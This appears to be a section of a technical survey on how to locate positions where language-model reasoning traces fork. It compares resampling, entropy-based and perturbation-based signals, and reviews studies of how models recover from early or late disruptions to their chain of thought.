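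Resampling at fewer positions also saves computation, but it can miss a fork. In *Forking Fast*, with 30 continuations per alternative, the error near forks was 0.067 when the researchers resampled every 4 tokens, 0.094 at every 8, and 0.159 at every 16. Wider spacing barely increased the error further, because by then the method was missing the forks altogether.

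## Estimating sensitive positions without resampling

Resampling a single response can take a million tokens or more, so researchers often use signals that need only one or a few passes through the model to guess where a response might fork. Few studies have tested whether these signals pick out the same positions as resampling. Most test something easier, such as whether the signals predict that a response is wrong.

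### Token entropy

The most common signal is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have 50 percent each.

Much of entropy's popularity as a stand-in for forking comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, a 2025 paper by Shenzhi Wang, Le Yu and colleagues on reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it wrote in successful attempts. According to a summary in Papamichalis and Ruane's *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), about 20 percent of the tokens in reasoning traces had high entropy, most of them were connecting words such as "wait" and "thus", and training on these tokens alone worked as well as training on all of them. Wang and colleagues called them "forking tokens", a term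 Bigelow and colleagues had already used.

The training result doesn't establish that these tokens change the outcome. After the model writes token $w$, this kind of training adjusts the score of each token $v$ in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[v = w] - p(v)$$

Training adjusts the score of a token the model wrote in proportion to one minus the token's probability, which is 0.01 for a probability of 99 percent and 0.5 for 50 percent. Tokens that the model was nearly certain to write therefore contribute little to training, whether or not an alternative would have changed the answer, so leaving them out should have little effect.

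Entropy can be a misleading guide to which positions affect the answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", and the final answer is the same either way. The entropy at that position is still 0.69 nats. At another position, the model might write a plus sign with a probability of 95 percent and a minus sign with 5 percent. The entropy there is only 0.20 nats, but the two signs lead to different answers.

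The mutual information between a token and the final answer, meaning how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the answer, can't exceed the token's entropy. A position with zero entropy therefore can't fork in ordinary sampling. But a search for the highest-entropy positions would keep the first example, where the mutual information is 0, and discard the second, where it is 0.20.

### Planning tokens

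In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with tokens in planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they collected short word sequences from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most planning tokens were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. But fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the others reflected only variation in phrasing or calculation.

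The 10 percent figure is less damaging than it seems, because planning phrases are rare. If they made up 3 percent of all tokens, they would make up only a tenth of the high-entropy group even if all of them belonged to it.

Planning phrases are also an imperfect guide to forking. The phrase list includes "let's try a different approach" even when the new approach doesn't change the answer, and it omits a minus sign even when the sign does change the answer. Bogdan and colleagues found by resampling that planning sentences mattered more than calculations, so the comparison has some value, but Wang and colleagues did not resample the tokens themselves.

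They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with an added reward for high entropy at every token. It scored lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning on five of six mathematics benchmarks. On MATH500, for example, it scored 57.4 percent rather than 77.6 percent. Giving extra weight to planning tokens instead raised all six scores. Rewarding high entropy at every token is therefore a poor way to train this model, but these results don't show at which tokens its reasoning can branch.

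### Entropy over wording and entropy over content

Papamichalis and Ruane's own study, from September 2026, splits entropy into parts. They made a list of 71 connecting words, plus formatting tokens, and treated every other token as content. If $s$ is the total probability of the tokens on the list, then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{wording}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

The first term, $H_b(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$, is the uncertainty about whether a listed token comes next. $H_{\text{wording}}$ is the uncertainty about which listed token comes next if one does, and $H_{\text{content}}$ is the uncertainty about which content token comes next otherwise.

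Suppose that at position A, the model is equally likely to write a connecting word or a content token. It chooses evenly among four connecting words, but between the two possible content tokens, it picks one 98 percent of the time. The total entropy is about 1.4, but the content entropy is only 0.1. At position B, the model writes a connecting word 2 percent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among three numbers. The total entropy is about 1.2 and the content entropy is 1.1. Total entropy is therefore higher at A, although the model is far less certain about the content at B.

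Let $\delta$ be the difference in content entropy between two positions and $\gamma$ the difference in the rest of their entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the two rankings disagree exactly when $\delta$ and $\delta + \gamma$ have opposite signs. In the example, $\delta$ is about −1.0 and $\delta + \gamma$ is about 0.3.

Such reversals are common in practice. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote solutions to MATH-500 problems, total entropy and content entropy ranked 15 percent of random pairs of positions in opposite orders. Only 59 percent of the tokens in the top fifth by total entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy. For the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the overlap was 16 percent.

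Content entropy can still be high where the reasoning doesn't fork, because two interchangeable nouns both count as content. Ignoring connecting words may also discard real forks, since "but" and "so" often lead to different continuations. In the reasoning model, the connecting word carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token (two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69 nats). However, a different next token doesn't necessarily lead to a different answer.

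The researchers tested both kinds of entropy by deleting half the tokens from the model's finished GSM8K solutions and asking it to answer from what remained. Keeping the tokens with the highest total entropy gave 19.9 percent accuracy, worse than keeping random tokens (38.7 percent). Keeping those with the highest content entropy gave 52.2 percent, but keeping a random unbroken block of text gave 61.6 percent. Much of the accuracy came from copying answers already stated in the solutions. After the researchers removed those statements, no method of scoring individual tokens beat the random block in any setup. The test measures which tokens the model needs to read off an answer, whereas resampling measures which tokens would have changed the answer if the model had written something else in their place.

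### Testing high-entropy candidates with continuations

Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, use entropy only to choose candidates. Their models, all trained from Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents referred to the same fact. For each response, the method works as follows:

1. Find the five positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, replace the token with each of the three most probable alternatives.
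3. Generate ten continuations from each alternative.
4. Count the position as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original response.

This takes 150 continuations per response, far fewer than testing every position would. It can reject high-entropy choices that don't affect the answer, such as "company" or "company's". In one response, the choices that passed included "2024" versus "2023" and "different" versus "consistent".

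Pang and colleagues don't report what share of the high-entropy candidates passed, which would have directly measured how often high entropy indicates a fork. The method also can't find forks at low-entropy positions, because it never tests them.

Another weakness is that the method doesn't generate continuations from the original token for comparison. Suppose the original response ended in "yes", but 60 percent of continuations from that position end in "no" whichever token comes next. The alternatives would then tend to pass the test even though the choice of token has no effect. Small samples also cause errors. If each of the three alternatives truly changed the answer 40 percent of the time, which is below the threshold, the position would still pass about 42 percent of the time by chance.

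### Disturbing the input vectors

A signal can also come from changing the model's input slightly and checking which of the tokens it wrote become more or less probable. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, start with a finished response and add random noise to the vectors of all its tokens and those of the question. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 for each number in a vector. The model then reads the whole text once and assigns a new probability to every token it had written. After 20 rounds with fresh noise, the score of token $x_t$ is

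$$\mathrm{Pert}(x_t) = \mathrm{Var}_{\varepsilon}\left[\ln p(x_t \mid \text{disturbed earlier vectors})\right]$$

In a logic puzzle about players swapping positions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder when the correct word was "right". When the input was undisturbed, "left" had a probability of 77.3 percent. In one disturbed run, it fell to 69.6 percent, while "right" gained almost as much. A later sentence began with "At", which had a probability of only 25.2 percent because "After" and "Now" would have worked just as well. Its probability fell only slightly, to 24.8 percent.

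A simplified case with only two possible tokens helps explain the difference. For noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, the score of the written token is approximately

$$\sigma^2\,(1-p)^2\,\left|\nabla (z_1 - z_2)\right|^2$$

where $p$ is its probability, $z_1 - z_2$ is its score minus that of the alternative, and $\nabla$ denotes the derivative with respect to the earlier vectors. If the alternatives are synonyms, their scores should rise and fall together, so the difference between them hardly changes. "Left" and "right" depend on details of the earlier text, so noise affects them differently.

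The method can still miss rare alternatives because of the factor $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.25 when the written token has a probability of 50 percent and 0.0025 when that probability is 95 percent. To get the same score in the second case, the gap between the two tokens would have to respond ten times as strongly.

Wen and colleagues also tested a disturbance chosen to make the whole response less probable. They calculated which direction to move each number in the vectors, moved it by 0.0001, and measured how much the log-probability of each token fell. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, or about 0.3 seconds for responses that took almost 13 seconds to generate. Like the random version, it requires access to the model's internals.

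They ran both methods on responses that contained an error, using 300 mathematics responses and 300 logic responses per model. A language model marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and people agreed with it in 93.9 percent of the 180 cases they checked. A sentence's score is the highest score of any token in it. The table gives the share of responses in which the first wrong sentence was among the highest-scoring 10 percent of sentences.

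| Model and task | Token entropy | Random noise | Chosen disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 23% | 33% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 14% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic | 18% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B, logic | 13% | 28% | 35% |

Both kinds of disturbance were clearly better than entropy at finding the first error, though they still missed it in more than half of the responses. On difficult science questions, the chosen disturbance found it in 32 percent of responses from gpt-oss-20b, compared with 18 percent for entropy, and in 36 percent of responses from Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 28 percent. Disturbance worked poorly for finding invented facts in biographies, where a method that compares several complete responses did much better.

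The first wrong sentence isn't necessarily a fork, because a model might make the same mistake every time it reaches that point. The decision that led to the mistake might also have come several sentences earlier, in a sentence that was true.

A second experiment comes closer to resampling. The researchers took responses in which every step was correct but repeated attempts at the same question often reached a different answer. They regenerated each flagged sentence ten times from the text before it and counted how often the new sentence contained an error. Among the top 10 percent of sentences in each response, ranked by each measure, the highest error rate averaged 19 to 31 percent for the chosen disturbance and 9 to 23 percent for entropy, depending on the model and task. The chosen disturbance had the higher average in all four comparisons.

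This is the best evidence that any of these signals agrees with resampling, but it is only a partial check. Wen and colleagues regenerated only the flagged sentences, so the experiment can't show how many risky sentences the method missed. They also stopped each regeneration after one sentence, although the model might have corrected the error later. The figures are also inflated because each is the highest of several rates, and each rate is based on only ten samples. If three sentences each had a true error rate of 5 percent, the highest measured rate would average about 11 percent. This inflation affects every method, so it doesn't explain the advantage over entropy.

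### Instability within a single run

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, use only the probabilities that a model assigns while writing, which some commercial services make available. At each step, they compare the probabilities of the next token, $p_t$, with those at the previous step, $p_{t-1}$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t-1} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + p_{t-1})$$

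$D_t$ is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 0.69 if the two steps have no possible tokens in common. Adding the entropy gives the instability at that step, and the highest value is the score for the whole response:

$$I_t = D_t + H_t, \qquad S = \max_t I_t$$

Chen and colleagues tested whether $S$ predicts wrong answers from six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher $S$ than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The AUC was 64 to 71 percent on GSM8K and 57 to 68 percent on HotpotQA.

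Nearly all of this predictive power comes from entropy. On 300 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B, the full signal had an AUC of 65.7 percent, the highest entropy alone 65.0 percent, and the highest $D_t$ alone 51.1 percent. Ordinary grammar probably explains why $D_t$ adds so little. After "the total", the likely next tokens are words such as "is", and after "is" they are numbers. The likely tokens can therefore change almost completely at every step, even in a good sentence.

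The timing of the peak may add some information. In 100 responses from Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 46 percent when instability peaked in the first quarter of the response and 14 percent when it peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has more time to recover from early instability. However, the 14 percent figure comes from only 14 responses, two of which were correct. The groups also contain different problems, so late peaks may partly reflect harder problems.

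On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the signal reversed, and correct responses were usually less stable than wrong ones. The model answered only about 8 of 300 questions correctly, so this is weak evidence about ReClor in general. It does show that a model's wrong answers can be stable, and such errors would be hard to detect with any signal based on instability.

The study did not resample at the peaks, so the AUC doesn't measure whether the signal finds forks. A response can have a high score and end in a wrong answer even if its peak is not where the answer changed.

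### Branching at selected positions

*Fork-Think with Confidence* uses a signal of this kind to improve accuracy. A common approach is to generate many solutions from the start and take the most frequent answer. Fork-Think instead generates up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding, selects one position in that text, generates 32 continuations from there, and takes their most frequent answer.

The researchers compared Fork-Think with generating 32 solutions from the start, using three reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and the science questions in GPQA. Fork-Think was more accurate in five of the nine combinations of model and question set, equal in one and less accurate in three. The differences ranged from 4.8 points worse to 4.0 points better. It saved tokens more consistently than it improved accuracy, using 3 to 30 percent fewer, partly because the continuations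 share the opening text.

The way the method selects its branching point is puzzling. It calculates the average log-probability of the ten most likely tokens,

$$c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j, \qquad k = 10$$

and branches where $c$ is lowest, which the paper describes as the point of lowest confidence. But the formula gives low values when the model is certain. With two tokens, an even split gives −0.69, while a split of 99 to 1 percent gives −2.31.

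The token counts suggest that the experiments followed the formula. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, branching at the highest $c$ used 17.9 million tokens, close to the 18.8 million for branching at the highest entropy, while branching at the lowest $c$ used 14.2 million. If the experiments did follow the formula, Fork-Think normally branches where the model is almost certain of the next token, which could explain why so many of its branching points are digits and equals signs.

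Branching at the position with the lowest $c$ and at the one with the highest gave accuracies within 2.5 points of each other in five of six comparisons. The exception was Phi-4 on AIME 2024, where accuracy was 77.3 percent at the lowest $c$ and 67.8 percent at the highest. The study didn't test random positions, so it can't show that the selected positions are better than arbitrary ones.

Even with random positions for comparison, voting accuracy would be a weak test of whether a position is a fork. In *Forking Fast*, the distribution of answers barely changed between forks for most of a response. Branching anywhere between the same two forks would give about the same mix of answers, and so about the same vote, whether or not the next token mattered.

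A better test could group the 32 existing continuations by their first token and compare the answers between groups, which would require no new text. This would work best for the version that branches at the highest entropy, because where the model is nearly certain of the next token, almost all 32 would begin with the same one. Each group would be small, but pooling the results over many problems could show how often the choice of token at a high-entropy position affects the answer.

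## Early and late disturbances and how models recover

The most direct way to compare early and late positions is to disturb the same reasoning trace at several points and count how often the model still reaches the right answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this on a large scale in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* and found that early changes do more harm. Other studies find larger effects late in a run, but they changed and measured different things.

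### Seven changes at five positions

von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's correct trace after about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length and made one of seven changes there:

- adding a correct next step written by another model
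- paraphrasing the whole trace up to the cut
- inserting random characters until they made up a third of the last step
- replacing the last step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph
- adding a plausible but wrong next step
- adding a false mathematical statement
- replacing the last step with the opening of a line of reasoning on another subject

The model then continued its own changed trace eight times, for about 2.9 million continuations in total. It counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

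The models recovered in most cases, often almost perfectly. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B answered 99.8 percent correctly after one wrong step at the 30 percent mark, and 99.1 percent after five wrong steps with a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy fell from 63.4 to 45.6 percent.

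Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B took over disturbed traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the 30 percent mark, it was robust on 97.1 percent of problems. The small model was robust on only 65.3 percent when it continued its own traces, and on 67.1 percent when it took over from QwQ-32B.

The choice of problems favors recovery. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models, including the smallest, had solved. Such problems may be so easy for a 32-billion-parameter model that it can ignore a damaged trace and start again. The advantage of larger models therefore partly reflects how easy the problems were for them. Recovery could be much rarer on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

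The position effect also lacks a baseline, because none of the 35 versions of each trace restarts the model without a change. The proof by Bachmann and colleagues implies that later prefixes from correct traces should lead to more correct answers on average, even without a disturbance. Suppose an unchanged restart succeeds 90 percent of the time at the 10 percent mark and 99 percent at the 90 percent mark, while a disturbed restart succeeds 85 and 94 percent of the time. The disturbance then lowers the success rate by five percentage points at both positions, even though the disturbed model does worse at the early one.

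### Expressions of doubt

After most of the changes, the models expressed doubt about the preceding text more often. von Recum and colleagues had a language model check the next 20 sentences for signs that the earlier reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. In undisturbed traces, 15.3 percent of sentences contained such signs. The share rose right after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

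In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was working on a problem about a two-digit number when the researchers inserted a paragraph about slavery in the United States. The model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. When they instead inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model compared it with the wording of the problem and rejected it. Both recoveries relied on the original problem, which the researchers had left intact.

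Traces that ended correctly contained only slightly more doubt than those that did not, which is weak evidence that doubt causes recovery. A test on the logic problems provides better evidence. The researchers added the word "Wait" right after each change. For changes at the 10 percent mark, this raised the share of problems on which a model was robust by 0.3 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the model. For changes at the 90 percent mark, the effect ranged from almost nothing to 4.2 points.

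Adding "Wait" helped most when the model had just read the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. At the 10 percent mark, it raised the average score across models by 20.5 points. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, the average without "Wait" must have been below 80 percent, so models often failed to recover from this change. After a wrong step, adding "Wait" raised the score by less than one point at every position. But eight of the nine models already answered at least 94 percent of questions correctly after a wrong step at the 30 percent mark, which left little room for improvement.

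Prompting a model to doubt itself can also lower its accuracy. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, inserted a sentence beginning with "Wait" whenever Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about to give its final answer to a grade-school math problem. Accuracy fell by 30.5 points. When they inserted it only in the 12 percent of cases where a separate predictor expected an error, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. This model has no special training in long reasoning, and most of its answers were already right. Such prompts seem to help only when the model has made an error that it can find.

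Paraphrasing had the opposite effect and reduced doubt. Only 6.8 percent of sentences in the paraphrased traces expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in 7.6 percent of their sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, which von Recum and colleagues attribute to the loss of self-correction. Lost content could explain part of the drop, because a separate model judged that 7 percent of the sampled mathematics paraphrases and 8 percent of the logic paraphrases were not equivalent to the originals. Paraphrasing also rewrote the whole trace up to the cut, whereas the other changes affected a single step.

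### What recovery costs

A model can recover and answer correctly but need much more reasoning to do so. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made traces 53 to 665 percent longer than the originals, depending on the model. The average increase was 229 percent, but two models account for much of it, and the median was 158 percent. Inserting a wrong step added less length, between 9 and 32 percent in eight of the nine models.

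The exception was Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces became about five times as long even after a correct step from another model, so restarting this model partway through a trace may alone cause much of the increase. In the other eight models, a correct step changed the length by −0.3 to 14 percent, so most of their extra text after a Wikipedia paragraph is a response to the paragraph.

Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven models by 22 to 62 percent but more than tripled the length of the other two models' traces. Less doubt is therefore not linked to shorter reasoning in every model.

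### Wrong first steps

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reports that final accuracy is about 40 percentage points lower when the first step is wrong. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not change the first step. They collected 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and excluded the problems that a model always or never solved. They then cut each trace after its first step, made the model answer immediately, and counted the step as correct if the answer was right. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 79.7 percent of traces with a correct first step ended in the right answer, compared with 39.7 percent of the others.

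Hard problems produce both more wrong first steps and more wrong final answers, which could create such a gap even if the first step had no influence. The researchers therefore split the problems into three groups by how often the model solved them:

| How often the model solved the problem | Final accuracy after a correct first step | Final accuracy after a wrong first step |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 56.7% | 14.0% |
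| 33–67% | 80.2% | 43.9% |
| Over 67% | 97.2% | 63.9% |

Difficulty can't explain the whole gap. The model solved each problem in the hardest group at most 33 percent of the time. If the first step made no difference, traces in that group with a correct first step could not have succeeded more often than that, but they succeeded 56.7 percent of the time. Chance decides which first step the model writes for a given problem, much as in a randomized experiment, so the first step does affect the outcome. The size of the effect within a single problem remains unclear, because each group still mixes easier and harder problems.

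A "first step" may also contain a complete first attempt at the problem, because the researchers ended it where the model used a phrase such as "Alternatively". When the model is forced to answer and gets it wrong, it may simply not have finished its calculation.

In their other experiment, the researchers did change the text, shifting the result in a correct first step by 1 or 10. This first step was the model's own finished solution, without the sentences that stated the answer outright, placed at the start of a new trace. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively". Accuracy for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94.8 percent with the correct number to 28.5 percent with the wrong one. It fell from 100 to 85.8 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version, and from 100 to 78.7 percent for Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested.

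This shows that a wrong number near the start can change the answer, even in a large model. However, the correct version practically gives the model the answer. A third version with no supplied solution would show whether the wrong number does harm or merely fails to help. The researchers also didn't insert the same error later in a trace, so the experiment can't show that early errors do more damage than late ones.

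Their method for saving computation suggests that the opening itself has a smaller effect. They generated the first 512 tokens of 64 traces, had another model score these openings, and finished only the 16 traces with the highest scores. A majority vote among these 16 was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a vote among 16 ordinary traces. The first 512 tokens therefore contain some information about the outcome, though voting can hide differences between individual traces.

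### The commitment boundary

If a model settles on its answer partway through a trace, a disturbance should matter less after that point. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point by cutting traces after every sentence and forcing the model to answer. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the most likely first token of the answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in this probability:

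$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If confidence after five successive sentences is 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.91 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises most. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the increase was usually concentrated in one sentence. The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning corrected the model's initial answer and raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This excludes problems the model could answer without reasoning, which may have no such boundary.

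The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, Gemma-4-26B reached it after an average of 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Much of the text after that point was rechecking and phrases of doubt, but the forced answer hardly changed.

The researchers also altered numbers before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 problems. Changing 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary left the final answer intact in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent for changes after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent, so heavy changes to the later text still altered more than a quarter of the answers. The setup also makes later changes look less harmful by comparison, because the model could still read the correct reasoning before the boundary,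 whereas the researchers removed everything after the boundary when they tested earlier changes.

The test doesn't measure recovery because the model had to answer immediately in both conditions. This may explain why doubt appears useless here but helpful in the experiments of von Recum and colleagues. A check that finds no error doesn't change the answer, but it could be essential after someone has inserted a wrong number.

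In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured commitment on short yes-or-no arithmetic questions without cutting the trace. At each token, they compared the probabilities that Qwen3-4B assigned to the two possible answers. They defined commitment as the point after which the eventual answer stayed ahead with a probability of at least 88 percent. Commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the answer, which appeared about 37 to 54 tokens into the response.

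In eight incorrect responses to one type of question, the model's preference had also settled on the wrong verdict, an average of 19 tokens before the model wrote it. Shifting this preference directly inside the network didn't reliably change the written answer, so a stable preference doesn't necessarily control the answer.

### Starting again late in a trace

A model that gives a confident answer when forced to stop might still give a different one if allowed to continue. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested this by cutting responses after 75 percent of their tokens and having the model rewrite the rest. They left the prefix unchanged, so only the random choice of later tokens differed.

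Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four sets of problems. For GPT-OSS-120B, 66.0 percent of correct answers to difficult science questions reappeared, compared with 22.3 percent of wrong ones. On AIME 2025, the figures were 95.5 and 61.7 percent. The averages include only problems that a model solved some of the time, so the gap isn't simply due to correct answers coming from easier problems.

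Some of the gap would appear even if the retained text had no influence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40 percent of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5 percent of the time. Restarting from scratch would reproduce a correct answer 40 percent of the time and any particular wrong answer only 5 percent. The comparison is still useful for choosing among answers. The researchers gave more weight to answers that reappeared and matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

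These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model firmly commits to an answer at the boundary. For gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues placed the average boundary before the 75 percent mark on every set of problems. Yet when Iwase and colleagues restarted the same model at that mark on AIME 2025, it changed 12 percent of its correct answers and 57 percent of its wrong ones. The two studies selected problems and traces differently, and some individual boundaries fall later than average, which may explain part of the discrepancy. But a forced answer also shows only what the model would say if it had to stop, which can differ from the answer it would reach if it continued.

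In the recovery experiments, von Recum and colleagues disturbed only traces that had ended correctly, which are more stable than wrong ones. Disturbing traces that were heading for a wrong answer might change the outcome more often, and some of those changes would be improvements.

### Late differences in hidden states

Sun and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions look similar at first and differ near the end. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve grade-school problems in numbered steps, recorded the final-layer hidden state just before each step, and measured how far it moved from one step to the next. Between the first two steps, it moved 170.1 units in correct solutions and 169.8 in incorrect ones. Between the last step and the answer, it moved 115.0 units in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

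They also trained classifiers to predict from the hidden states whether the answer would be correct. Classifiers that used the first two steps had an average AUC of 0.63, about the same as a classifier that only counted the steps. Guessing would give 0.50. Classifiers that used the end of the solution averaged 0.83.

Two solutions can cover equal distances along different paths, just as two people can each walk 170 meters from the same corner and end up on different streets. The classifiers have a related weakness, because they learn from many problems at once and can only pick up signs that errors have in common. Choosing "Mia" over "Robin" early in the actress question may decide the answer, but the name "Mia" isn't a general sign of error. Late in a solution, the model may show more general signs of error, such as low confidence.

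The classifier's AUC also dropped from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder mathematics, and to 0.60 on the same grade-school problems when the model chose its own format. The researchers did not disturb the solutions in this comparison, so it shows when errors become detectable, which could be many steps after their cause.

### Scientific agents over many turns

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. The researchers turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, where later turns depend on earlier results, and changed the information given to the model at one turn. They tested eight recent models from four companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the loss in task accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the paper's figures for the eight models.

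| Change | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scientific terms | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Changed units or scales | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Changed or reused symbols | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| A missing condition | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| A statement that contradicts earlier results | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| A correlation treated as a cause | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| An unsuitable method | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

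Late changes did more damage than early ones in every row, but two kinds of change did the most damage in the middle. The pattern varied between models. For the unsuitable method, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 43.0 points from early changes and 75.2 from late ones. Without that model, the average losses would be 28.8 points early, 34.4 in the middle and 31.9 late.

Lyu and colleagues also found more invalid reasoning after late changes, but their measure makes this result likely because it averages over all turns from the change to the end of the task. One bad turn lowers the score by 10 points if ten turns remain and by 50 points if two do. Task accuracy doesn't have this problem, so the table is better evidence.

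Failures in these tasks often appeared late even when the change came earlier. When a citation was invalid or misattributed, 74 percent of the resulting failures appeared at least two turns later. Of the failures that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9 percent persisted to the end. That figure leaves out harmless changes and failures confined to one turn, so it isn't directly comparable with the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues reported.

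### Why the results differ

The studies rarely made the same change at the same kind of position:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Where the effect was larger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | Correct traces with one of seven changes | Early | Easy problems, no unchanged restart |
| *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* | Right and wrong first steps | Tested only at the start | Steps of very different lengths |
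| Scalena and colleagues | Altered numbers before and after the boundary | Before the boundary | No chance to recover |
| Iwase and colleagues | Restarts of correct and wrong traces | Tested only at 75 percent | No early position |
| Sun and colleagues | Hidden states in correct and wrong solutions | Late | No disturbance |
| Lyu and colleagues | Tasks with and without altered information | Late or in the middle | Stricter test of success |

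In the agent tasks, the kind of disturbance matters more than its position. For six of the seven changes, placing the change late instead of early increased the loss by 1 to 8 points, while the loss among different changes placed early ranged from 3 to 44 points. A paragraph about slavery is easy to recognize as irrelevant to a number puzzle, but a wrong unit in the instructions looks like part of the task, and a model may have no other source to check it against. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, the original question always remained available.

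The two studies also define success differently. Von Recum and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a model could follow a wrong step for a while and still succeed. Lyu and colleagues also required a valid solution process, which a late change can invalidate even when the final answer is right.

Another possible explanation is how much room a model has left to correct itself. A reasoning model can make more room by writing more. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph 90 percent of the way through a trace lengthened it by an average of 239 percent, about as much as inserting one at the 10 percent mark. The agent tasks had a fixed number of turns, so a late disturbance left fewer chances to notice the problem. Lyu and colleagues suggest this explanation, but it can't be the only cause because it doesn't explain why the middle is sometimes the worst position.

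Commitment could explain why single traces are sensitive to early changes. The 10 percent mark comes before the average boundary in both Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-20b, and the 70 and 90 percent marks come after it. But von Recum and colleagues tested other models and did not locate the boundaries in their traces. A direct test would make the same change just before and just after the boundary and let the model continue. In an agent task, each turn may require its own result, so a model might commit many times. A disturbance late in the task could then still come before the commitment that matters.

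How early a disturbance comes depends on whether position is measured in tokens or as a share of the trace. Scalena and colleagues found that traces in which gpt-oss-20b first settled on a different answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others. Token 150 is about halfway through a 306-token trace but only 22 percent of the way through a 688-token one. Coding agents usually diverge within the first 1 percent of a run. Von Recum and colleagues introduced their earliest disturbance at about 10 percent, which is some 800 tokens into an 8,000-token trace, so their experiments don't show how sensitive the first few dozen tokens are.

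## The first tokens of a reply and the refusal of harmful requests

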